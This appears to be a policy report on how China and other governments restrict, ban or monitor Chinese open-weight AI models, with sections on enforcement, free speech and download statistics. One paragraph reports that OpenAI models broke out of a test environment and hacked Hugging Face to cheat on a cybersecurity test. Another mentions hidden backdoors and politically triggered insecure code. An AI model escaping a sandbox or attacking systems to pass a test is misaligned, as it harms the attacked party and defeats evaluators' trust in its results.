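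The blocks were concentrated in a few places. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors from at least 51 of its provincial government's subdomains since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. Brussee found no sign of a single national plan. Inspectors fail a government website if it leaks state secrets, and a failure can damage an official's career. They also check that pages load quickly, but the rules don't require them to test this from abroad. A local official can therefore reduce the risk of a leak by blocking foreign visitors without hurting the site's inspection result. Brussee calls the evidence for this explanation circumstantial.

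One of the motives is Chinese officials' worry that foreigners can combine many harmless public documents into something sensitive. Officials therefore can't judge the danger of each document separately. The same reasoning could apply to datasets on ModelScope, but it fits model weights less well because their value to a foreigner is usually obvious.

Commercial databases are a closer precedent for a model repository than government websites. In 2022 and 2023, after action by China's internet regulator, foreigners lost access to several of them, including the company register Qichacha and the academic database CNKI. The operators used methods such as demanding a Chinese phone number, which the authorities can link to an identity card, or cancelling foreign customers' licences, rather than blocking foreign IP addresses. ModelScope could introduce a similar phone requirement without new technology.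 GitCode already had one in 2024 for developers who wanted to claim their projects.

Such a barrier would work better for a database than for a model. A foreign scholar who loses access to CNKI also loses any articles added later, and can't easily copy the whole collection beforehand. A model is one set of files, which one person with a Chinese phone number could download and upload to Hugging Face. Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers also publish there, so closing ModelScope to foreigners would achieve little unless the state stopped those uploads too.

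## Restrictions on foreign open models by the countries that use them

Once a Chinese developer has released a model, other governments can't stop its export, but they can forbid their own agencies, companies or residents from using it. So far they have mostly applied such rules to online services and government computers. The United States spent much of 2026 debating whether to restrict private use of Chinese open-weight models, but had not done so by early December.

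### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025. People could use it through the company's app and website, which send every question to servers in China, or download the weights and run them elsewhere without sending DeepSeek any data. The table shows what governments restricted over the next few weeks.

| Government | Public app | Official computers | Private use of the weights |
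|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | No separate rule | Unaffected |
| South Korea | DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the privacy regulator's request | Several ministries blocked the service | Unaffected |
| Taiwan | Unaffected | Banned across the public sector | Unaffected |
| Australia | Unaffected | Banned on federal government systems | Unaffected |
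| Some US agencies and states | Unaffected | Banned by each under its own rules | Unaffected |

Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek under privacy law, which applies to companies that collect personal data but gives a regulator little power over model weights that people run offline. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator issued its order on 30 January. The company cooperated in South Korea, where it stopped new downloads of its app in mid-February, changed its privacy policy and brought the app back on 28 April. South Koreans could download the weights from Hugging Face throughout.

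Taiwan and Australia restricted public employees' use of DeepSeek. Australia's order covers the company's products as well as its app and website, so it may also bar agencies from running the model weights on their own servers.

### The American order against DeepSeek

In the United States, each agency at first decided for itself whether to allow DeepSeek. A Senate bill, listed by Congress Docket as *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would have set a common rule, but it covered only the DeepSeek application or a successor from the company's owner. It probably would not have covered an American firm's chatbot built on the downloaded weights.

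The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later issued a broader order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording seems to include the American chatbot, even if it never contacts China. National security systems are exempt.

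The government published the order on 20 October 2026, but Bot Mutiny gives its original release date as 24 July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the Homeland Security secretary's letter to 26 June. An agency that wants an exception must apply 60 days in advance and give a "compelling justification".

Several of the secretary's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service, which collects personal data and stores it in China. Those reasons don't apply to weights running on an agency's own machines, though the secretary's concern about malware might. The order doesn't cover private computers or personal use. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as hard to track.

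Contractors may also struggle to tell what they must remove. After an earlier order against the software company Acronis under the same law, the National Law Review wrote that contractors could only speculate about what counted as prohibited "use". The same question might arise if a programmer tests a DeepSeek model at home and writes code for an agency at work.

The order against DeepSeek names no other Chinese developer. In September, Reuters had reported that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The order would not have required the site's operators to remove that model.

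### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The argument over private use intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. Uren reports that independent rankings placed it first, second or third in the world, depending on the test. American laboratories now faced a free competitor that performed close to the level of their best products.

American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

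Distillation may not explain much of the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubted that it could account for the model's performance, even though OpenAI has an interest in blaming its rivals' success on copying. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the importance of distillation. Moonshot could have copied other models' outputs on a large scale and still have done most of the work itself. The accusation could then justify a penalty, but it would not be evidence that the penalty would slow Moonshot down.

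The Entity List also does little to keep a model out of the United States. It requires a licence to export certain American goods and technology to a listed company, but it doesn't forbid Americans to use what that company publishes. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has been on the list since January 2025, and American companies still run its models.

Full financial sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans from having any dealings with a company. Hugging Face would probably have to close a sanctioned developer's account. It would be harder to determine whether the law also required it to remove copies that other people had uploaded. Sanctions would also stop a large company from negotiating a commercial licence with the developer, which some Chinese developers now require of their biggest users.

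### What has taken effect

In October 2026 Chinese state media gave the impression that the United States had sanctioned Chinese AI developers over their models. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in Beijing Review, covers two separate measures, one of which is the DHS order. The report describes the order as a ban on products from "Chinese companies", although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

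The other measure imposed sanctions on five targets, but none was a developer of open-weight models sanctioned for distillation. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, announced the sanctions in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), dated 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) links the targets to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets. The targets are a company that Ding founded, an investment firm and three partnerships connected to that firm.

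| American measure | Target | Status | Effect on private use of Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Zhipu | In force since January 2025 | None directly |
| DHS order | DeepSeek | In force since summer 2026 | None, outside work for agencies |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Five entities linked to Ding | In force since 19 October 2026 | None directly |
| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities | Issued 16 November 2026 | None directly |
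| Disclosure by companies | American users of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | Public notice, but no ban |

No sanction or Entity List designation for distillation appears to have followed the threats of July. Reuters reported on 18 November that American officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies (carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). That description is too sweeping, because it overlooks the DHS order and the new chip rule, which the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes as closing off remote access to American hardware.

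### Pressure instead of a ban

The Trump administration may prefer to pressure American firms to drop Chinese AI models rather than ban the models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report in which government sources described such a plan. It would use procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that use the models.

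Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models. One example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

Disclosure would cost the government little and leave companies free to choose. It would work only if companies know which models they are using, and it would work best on well-known brands that fear bad publicity. A company might soften the notice with assurances like those Airbnb gave Reuters. Airbnb said that it used few Chinese models and ran them only through approved American providers, which kept its data separate. Using American providers addresses the concern about data going to China, but it would not remove a hidden flaw in the model.

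Some in Congress want firmer limits for government work. In a letter reported by Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on Chinese models at agencies and their contractors. He argued that developers could hide backdoors in the weights and that audits offer only limited assurance. A milder bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

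### The security case and the case for access

Some evidence supports the worry about hidden flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a topic that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The flaws could be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage, but they would put customers at risk in both cases.

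The essay also questions whether a rule can cover only critical uses, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. This is a good objection to narrow bans, but code from American models can end up there too, so testing the code may be more useful than tracing which model wrote it.

Keeping a model out of American companies does little to prevent its misuse. The joint House report on Chinese models describes breaches at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean ban on using DeepSeek in offices would not have stopped an attacker who already had the model.

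Opponents of broad limits stress price and independence from the big laboratories. Beijing Review's *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026) reports that in July, 179 American founders and companies represented by the Little Tech Association asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They wanted safeguards against specific risks instead of broad limits. The magazine is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in American opposition to restrictions, but the companies' costs are real. It cites Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees. The start-up's founder told NPR that moving to DeepSeek-V4 had cut the cost of running models to a tenth.

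Opponents of a ban got their most striking example in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant sending them real attack commands, which their safety filters blocked because the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker.

The company then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to help work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched. Hugging Face said that this took hours instead of days and that none of its sensitive data had to leave its machines. Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models would make no sense.

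The episode shows convincingly that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It is weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese, because Uren doesn't say whether Hugging Face tried an American open-weight model. The same lack of restrictions that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker. But a ban would have to allow for emergencies like this one, and the 60 days' notice in the DHS order would be useless to a company during a breach.

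### What the House committees found and recommended

Two House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers and security executives.

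The report's first finding is that Americans already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. In the foreword, the committee chairmen contrast the models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which inspectors can find on a tower and remove. The House Homeland Security Committee explains that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Replacing it can then take months.

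Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. A bank whose programmers use Cursor might therefore depend on a Chinese model without having chosen one, and a search of the bank's computers for files called "Kimi" would find nothing.

The three companies are good evidence that hidden use of Chinese models exists. But the committees could question them because their use had apparently already come to light, so these cases can't show how much use remains hidden.

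The report makes 12 recommendations. The headings cover building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes five of the proposals:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for tracing where models come from
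- create an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models and other components in a product
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

None of these five would forbid ordinary companies or private individuals from using Chinese models. That matches the chairmen's July call for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026).

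A bill of materials would help the bank in the example if Anysphere filled it in honestly, but it would be much less useful against a supplier who wanted to hide a model's origin. The American initiative has wider support than the restrictions. Cotton also asks for an open American ecosystem in his letter, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. If a good American model were as cheap as Qwen, many companies would switch without an order, and a ban would cost the others less.

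### What a ban on one model would require

If Congress banned the distribution and use of Kimi K3 in the United States, the ban would have very different effects on repositories, cloud providers, companies with saved copies, makers of derivatives and private users.

Hugging Face would have the simplest task. It could delete Moonshot's official files, then search for exact copies by hash and for compressed versions by name. Officials could check the result by visiting the site, and a large fine would give the company a strong reason to comply. The company would miss some renamed copies, and it would have to decide whether to remove the model for everyone or only for visitors in the United States, who could then get around the block with a VPN. ModelScope would still offer the files from China. The United States has no national filter to block ModelScope, so it would have to build one or accept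 that people could still download the files there.

A host's liability for copies it hasn't noticed would depend on the wording of the law. American law generally protects websites from civil claims over what their users upload, but not from federal criminal charges. A host that risked prosecution for every hidden copy might delete harmless models to be safe, while one that had to act only after a complaint would leave many copies up. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite approach, a legal safe harbour for open weights.

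A cloud provider that offers Kimi K3 as a ready-made service could withdraw it within hours. This would cut off customers like Airbnb, which runs its Chinese models through American providers. But providers also rent out processors on which customers can run any software they choose. To find Kimi K3 on these, a provider would have to scan customers' private files, and encryption could prevent this. It would more likely require customers to agree not to run the model and close the accounts of any it found doing so.

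The model's size would make a restriction somewhat easier to enforce. At 1 byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 35 processors, which would cost about $875,000 at the earlier price of $25,000 each. Few organisations have that much hardware to spare, and those that rent it leave billing records. However, the records wouldn't show which model was running, and many legal models need as many processors.

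A company that had saved the weights on its own servers before the ban could go on using them without contacting anyone, so officials would learn of it only through an inspection, a leak or an employee. Federal contractors are easier to police, because they would have to certify that they don't use the model. If they lied, an employee who sued on the government's behalf could receive a share of the money recovered. Most large companies would probably comply even without inspections, since one unhappy engineer could expose them. A five-person start-up may be less likely to comply, because it has less to lose and fewer employees who might report it.

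A law that restricts Kimi K3 has to specify whether a derivative still counts as Kimi K3, for example if an American firm fine-tunes the model on legal documents and sells it as "CaseHelper". Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an inspector with both sets of files could compare them and see that they are similar. The firm could make this harder by reordering parts of the network in ways that don't affect its answers. An inspector who could only ask CaseHelper questions would have much weaker evidence.

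The firm might also train a new model on Kimi K3's answers. The new model's weights would not resemble the original's, even though it had learned much from Kimi K3. Enforcing a law that covered this would require tracing training data, which American companies already struggle to do when they accuse Chinese developers of distillation.

A ban would be almost impossible to enforce against private users. Download records from before the ban wouldn't show who had kept the file, and encryption would prevent an internet provider from seeing which model a customer downloaded from ModelScope. Hardly anyone could run Kimi K3 at home, so this difficulty would matter more for a ban on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which millions of people have a computer capable of running.

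The ban could quickly remove Kimi K3 from large American websites and cloud catalogues, and from most big companies over the following months. It would have much less effect on private copies and disguised derivatives.

### Free speech

Such a ban would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle notes that courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for weights is weaker, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers do study and publish weights, and a ban would also stop Americans from receiving a foreign publication. The Supreme Court protected similar access in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office for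 foreign communist propaganda before receiving it.

The US government's best precedent for banning a foreign open model is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. That law penalised app stores and hosting companies rather than users, and a workable ban on a model would probably do the same. But the Court relied on the danger that China could collect data about millions of Americans. That argument would apply to DeepSeek's app but not to weights on an American server, which send nothing to China by themselves. To ban the weights, the government would have to prove a different danger, such as hidden flaws or help with hacking, and explain why testing or a narrower rule wouldn't be enough.

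Using sanctions instead of a new law would also raise a legal problem. The main American sanctions statute doesn't let the president block the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exception to halt an earlier attempt to restrict TikTok. It is unclear whether judges would treat model weights the same way.

The measures now in force or under discussion carry less legal risk. A government has wide freedom to decide what software its agencies buy. Courts also tend to accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, although a company could object if it had to describe a model as dangerous rather than just as Chinese.

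## What restrictions have done to the spread of models

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. Over the following year, recorded downloads of language models from China grew about twelvefold, according to *The ATOM Report*. Chinese developers have also made many of the best open models while their government blocked Hugging Face. Neither fact proves that restrictions have no effect, because the models might have spread further without them. Estimating the difference would require knowing who gets a model, where they are and what they do with it, and download counts include little of this information.

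### What a download count measures

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files in the model's folder, by default a small configuration file, rather than completed transfers of the model's weights. It also counts HEAD requests, which ask for details about a file without fetching it, so a program can add a download just by checking whether its saved copy is up to date.

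If a company has 50 machines that each make this check every morning, they add 1,500 downloads in a month, even though the company uses only one model and already has it. Another company that downloads the same model once and shares it with 5,000 employees through an internal server adds only one download.

The public counts also don't show where users are. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers organisations a log of requests that includes the country, but only as a paid extra. Even that log would list a Shanghai user as being in Japan if their VPN ran through Tokyo, and it would miss downloads of copies stored on mirrors.

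A company such as Meta could use these logs to measure how much China's block reduced direct access to its models. It could compare downloads from mainland China before and after September 2023 with downloads from Hong Kong, where the site stayed open. The comparison would miss downloads through VPNs and mirrors, and no organisation appears to have published one.

### The Chinese share of downloads

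In August 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive told CNBC that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, notes that this message suits a company whose business is hosting open models. Hugging Face had already published the figure on 17 March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period covered as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

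These percentages group downloads by the country where the model was made, so a student in Beijing who downloads Llama adds to the American share. Other counts give quite different results.

| Source | Period | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | One download per user per day, credited to the uploader | 17.1% | 15.8% |
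| The Decoder, citing the same project | 2025 | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the site | 41% | 36.5% |
| *The ATOM Report* | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 leading language models | 56% | 36% |

The last row is calculated from the report's totals of 1.15 billion downloads for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. The second row comes from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

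Much of the gap between 17% and 44% probably comes from how each count credits repackaged models. In the lower count, by Longpre and colleagues, individuals and online groups without a clear country account for 57.6% of downloads. If someone downloads a compressed version of Qwen from one of these groups, the download counts toward the group instead of China. Hugging Face's two figures leave 22.5% for everyone outside China and the United States, so the company must have used a different rule. China leads in all four counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the definition.

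The lead also comes mostly from small models, and automated requests inflate the download counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. When *The ATOM Report* compares models with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 did worse than expected.

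Evidence of actual use is consistent with the download figures. The share of new adaptations built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, reports that developers added about 180 to 210 Qwen adaptations a day through the first seven months of 2026. This steady growth suggests regular use rather than brief excitement after each release. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a measure because its users and selection of models are unusual.

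Chinese models have become much more popular abroad since the first restrictions on DeepSeek. This growth shows that the restrictions didn't deter most developers from using Chinese models. But the restrictions didn't cover private use of the weights, so the growth can't be used to predict what would happen if a large country banned private use.

### Forks after American chip controls

American chip policy offers a different kind of evidence because it changed on known dates. Jin and colleagues counted forks (developers' copies) of GitHub projects in the weeks around four of these changes: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which supported American chipmaking, and the chip export limits of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

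The study compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity it associated with China with activity it associated with the United States. Compared with the week before an event, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the events that directly limited access to advanced chips.

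One explanation is that developers who expected to have fewer chips became more interested in models that others had already trained. Research priorities changed in a similar way, with Chinese papers on making models smaller or cheaper to run increasing relative to American ones after October 2022. If this explanation is right, the chip controls encouraged the spread of open models in China, as the backfire argument predicts.

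The weakest part of the study is how it identifies countries. It assigns forks by the hour of the day, counting those before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. On that clock, the Chinese period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but it also includes the working day in Berlin and Delhi and the morning in New York. The American period covers only 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. in New York during the summer.

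The Chinese period of the day is three times as long as the American one, so an even rise around the clock would have produced about three times as many extra forks in it. It actually had twelve times as many, so its length can't explain the whole difference. Chinese developers could be responsible for the rest, but so could Europeans or Indians. Comparing language-model projects with other projects removes the effect of general changes in activity at certain hours, but it would not remove the effect of a sudden European interest in language models.

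Other events may also have affected the results. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, a few weeks after the last set of chip controls. Developers might have forked more projects at that time even without the controls.

Even if the study is right about China, it covers restrictions on chips, not on repositories. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to look for existing models, but a block on Hugging Face makes those models harder to get, so the two restrictions could have opposite effects on the spread of models. Forking a project on GitHub also requires access to GitHub, so the study's data exclude people who moved to a Chinese platform or gave up.

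### Early adoption, papers and patents

Jin and colleagues also tracked forks of the official projects for particular models, counting each user once per project. In the first month after release, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 spread at similar rates in the two groups. Growth later levelled off in the American group but continued in the Chinese one, which ended up with far more forks.

Llama 3 came out in April 2024, when China had been blocking Hugging Face for at least seven months. If the block had delayed most Chinese developers by several weeks, uptake of the model should have started more slowly there. The similar start is some evidence against a long delay, but not strong evidence, because the study used the same guess about countries. A fork also copies a project's code and instructions, not the weights, so a developer could fork Llama 3 on the first day and still struggle to download the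 model.

Scientific papers show little sign that researchers' use of open models splits along national lines. Chinese and American researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates in their papers' titles and abstracts. Researchers at companies slightly preferred models from their own country, but companies in both countries used Chinese and American models.

American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance rules and fear of political scrutiny make companies reluctant to name Chinese models in a formal document. They think patents greatly understate how much American firms use these models.

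That is plausible, especially since Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese open models were starting to win over American businesses. But publication delay may explain part of the absence. The American patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after it is filed, so a company that began using DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and applied for a patent that summer might not appear in the records until 2027. Llama and ChatGPT had a head start of about two years. If mentions of Qwen stay rare in the patents of 2027 and 2028, reluctance to name it will be a better explanation than delay.

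### Natural experiments on blocked information

No comparable study isolates the effect of blocking a model repository, but researchers have studied what happens when people suddenly lose or gain access to other online services.

Google closed its censored search engine in mainland China in 2010 and sent users to its Hong Kong site, which the firewall made unreliable. In a 2020 study, Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang compared patents from mainland firms with patents from nearby economies where Google still worked, before and after the change. Mainland inventors became less likely to draw on distant fields of technology, and their inventions became less valuable, relative to the comparison group. Chinese users still had Baidu, a large domestic search engine, so a substitute apparently didn't prevent the loss.

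China's block of Instagram in September 2014 produced a more mixed result. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts followed people who had tagged their posts with locations in mainland China. Roughly half stopped posting when the block began, and many of the others used VPNs. One VPN app rose overnight from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to the top ten. Roberts's theory of friction would predict this result, in which many people stopped and others learned to evade the block.

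The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when people gain access. In an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, published in 2019, they gave randomly chosen students a free tool for getting past the firewall. Nearly half of those who got only the tool never activated it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Others got the tool and several months of encouragement, including rewards for answering questions about foreign news. These students kept reading such news after the rewards ended, and their political knowledge and opinions changed.

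### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is closer to the subject. The country's privacy regulator imposed it on 31 March 2023, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers and published two versions of their paper, with very different results.

The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. It found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version with a study of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared four working days before the ban with four after it, recording whether each user produced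 anything each day.

The later version found no significant change in overall output. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, and the ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. Even a fall of 0.9 points would be only about 4% of normal activity, so a large and lasting drop is unlikely. The two versions measured output differently, but the original 50% figure no longer looks like a good summary of the ban's effect.

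In the later version, the effect also depended on experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Across all users, however, the chance of closing a reported problem on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of its average level. ChatGPT may have helped with routine repairs but slowed beginners by giving them wrong answers that took time to correct, or just by distracting them.

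ChatGPT in 2023 was far worse at programming than current models, so beginners might lose much more from a similar ban today. The ban left GitHub Copilot available, and use of the anonymity network Tor and Google searches for VPNs both jumped in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore measured the effect of programmers losing easy access to one product for a few days, not the effect of losing AI assistance altogether.

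### What carries over to model files

A model has to be downloaded only once, so the studies of Instagram, Google and ChatGPT probably overstate how much a block hinders people who already know which model they want. They may be a better guide to how a block affects the discovery of models. A developer who knows the name of a Llama model can request it from a mirror. Without Hugging Face's search page and discussions, though, the developer might never find a little-known model for reading old handwriting that would have suited the project better. This loss would resemble the narrower searches that Zheng and Wang found, and it would not show up in the download counts of the models the developer did use.

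Demand probably differs too. Most of the students in Beijing had no pressing need for foreign news, while a programmer whose software won't start without a model has an immediate reason to look for one. The experiment's results may apply more to students who might have become interested in AI by browsing than to people who already work with it.

Files also spread more easily than knowledge because a copied model is identical to the original, while someone recounting an article may forget parts of it or describe it badly. Chen and Yang found only modest effects on students whose roommates read foreign news.

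### A simple model of access

The effect of a block on access depends on how much direct traffic it stops, how many files mirrors carry and how many blocked users turn to them. A simple formula combines the three:

access = (1 − b) + b × m × u

In the formula, b is the share of direct requests that the state blocks, m is the share of requested files available on mirrors, and u is the share of blocked users who use those mirrors. The first part, 1 − b, is the share of requests that get through directly, and the second is the share that are blocked but succeed through a mirror.

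| Situation | b | m | u | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most files are on mirrors, and most blocked users use them | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 73% |
| Most files are on mirrors, but fewer users use them | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 39% |
| Few files are on mirrors, and fewer users use them | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9% |

These inputs are not measurements. Nobody appears to have measured m or u for China, and even Berger and Shavitt's 98% is a share of DNS answers, not a value for b.

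The formula is still useful for comparing policies. Once good mirrors exist, improving the block achieves very little. In the first situation, raising b from 95% to 100% would reduce access only from 73% to 72%, while closing every mirror and leaving b at 95% would reduce it to 5%. Software that uses a mirror by default raises u and therefore increases access.

The value of m depends on whether it counts every repository equally or weights each by its downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. A mirror that held only those repositories would have an m of 0.015 by the first measure and 0.992 by the second. With b at 0.95 and u at 0.8, access would be 6% and 80% respectively. Most users would hardly notice the missing repositories, but a researcher who needed an obscure model would probably not find it.

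The formula also treats each request separately, but people share files, so a block that stops most individuals may still let a model reach most organisations. Suppose ten colleagues each try to get the same model, b is 0.95 and u is 0.4. If the model is on a mirror, each has a 43% chance of getting it, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. If it isn't on a mirror, each has only a 5% chance, but the group still has a 40% chance. These group figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten colleagues used the same office network.

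### What a delay is worth

Many restrictions delay access without preventing it. One way to judge a delay is to compare it with the time an open model takes to match a leading closed one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate of that time for hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the network attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. These and other results put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months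 for most of 2025.

AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them, and it warns against applying its results to other skills. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a similar gap in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026. The gap may have changed since AISI's tests, which didn't include Kimi K3, a model Uren considered a significant advance over those AISI had tested.

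The table compares this gap with several possible delays. The delays are illustrative, except for the transfer time, which follows from the file size.

| Cause of delay | Delay | Share of a four-month gap | Share of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a mirror and changing a setting | 1 day | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Waiting for a colleague to bring a copy | 1 week | 6% | 3% |
| Downloading 2.8 terabytes at 10 megabits per second | 26 days | 22% | 12% |
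| A licence review before release | 3 months | 75% | 43% |

A user who gets a new open model a week late is a week further behind users of closed models, who were already months ahead. If every model arrives a week late, the extra lag stays at a week. Delays add up only when one piece of work has to wait for another. For example, a project that needs 20 downloads in sequence, each a day late, finishes 20 days late.

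Even short delays can matter. Hugging Face reports that developers' interest in an open model lasts, on average, about six weeks after its release. A developer who waits two weeks misses a third of the period when others are most actively discussing the model, fixing its problems and building on it. The delay would hurt a start-up that wants to be first with a product more than a hospital that plans to use the same model for years.

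China's block of Hugging Face didn't stop its best developers from competing with American ones. By *The ATOM Report*'s measures, the leading Chinese open models overtook the leading American ones in late 2024, more than a year after the lasting block began. But the block affects these developers least, so their success doesn't show whether it slowed smaller firms or reduced the number of students entering the field.

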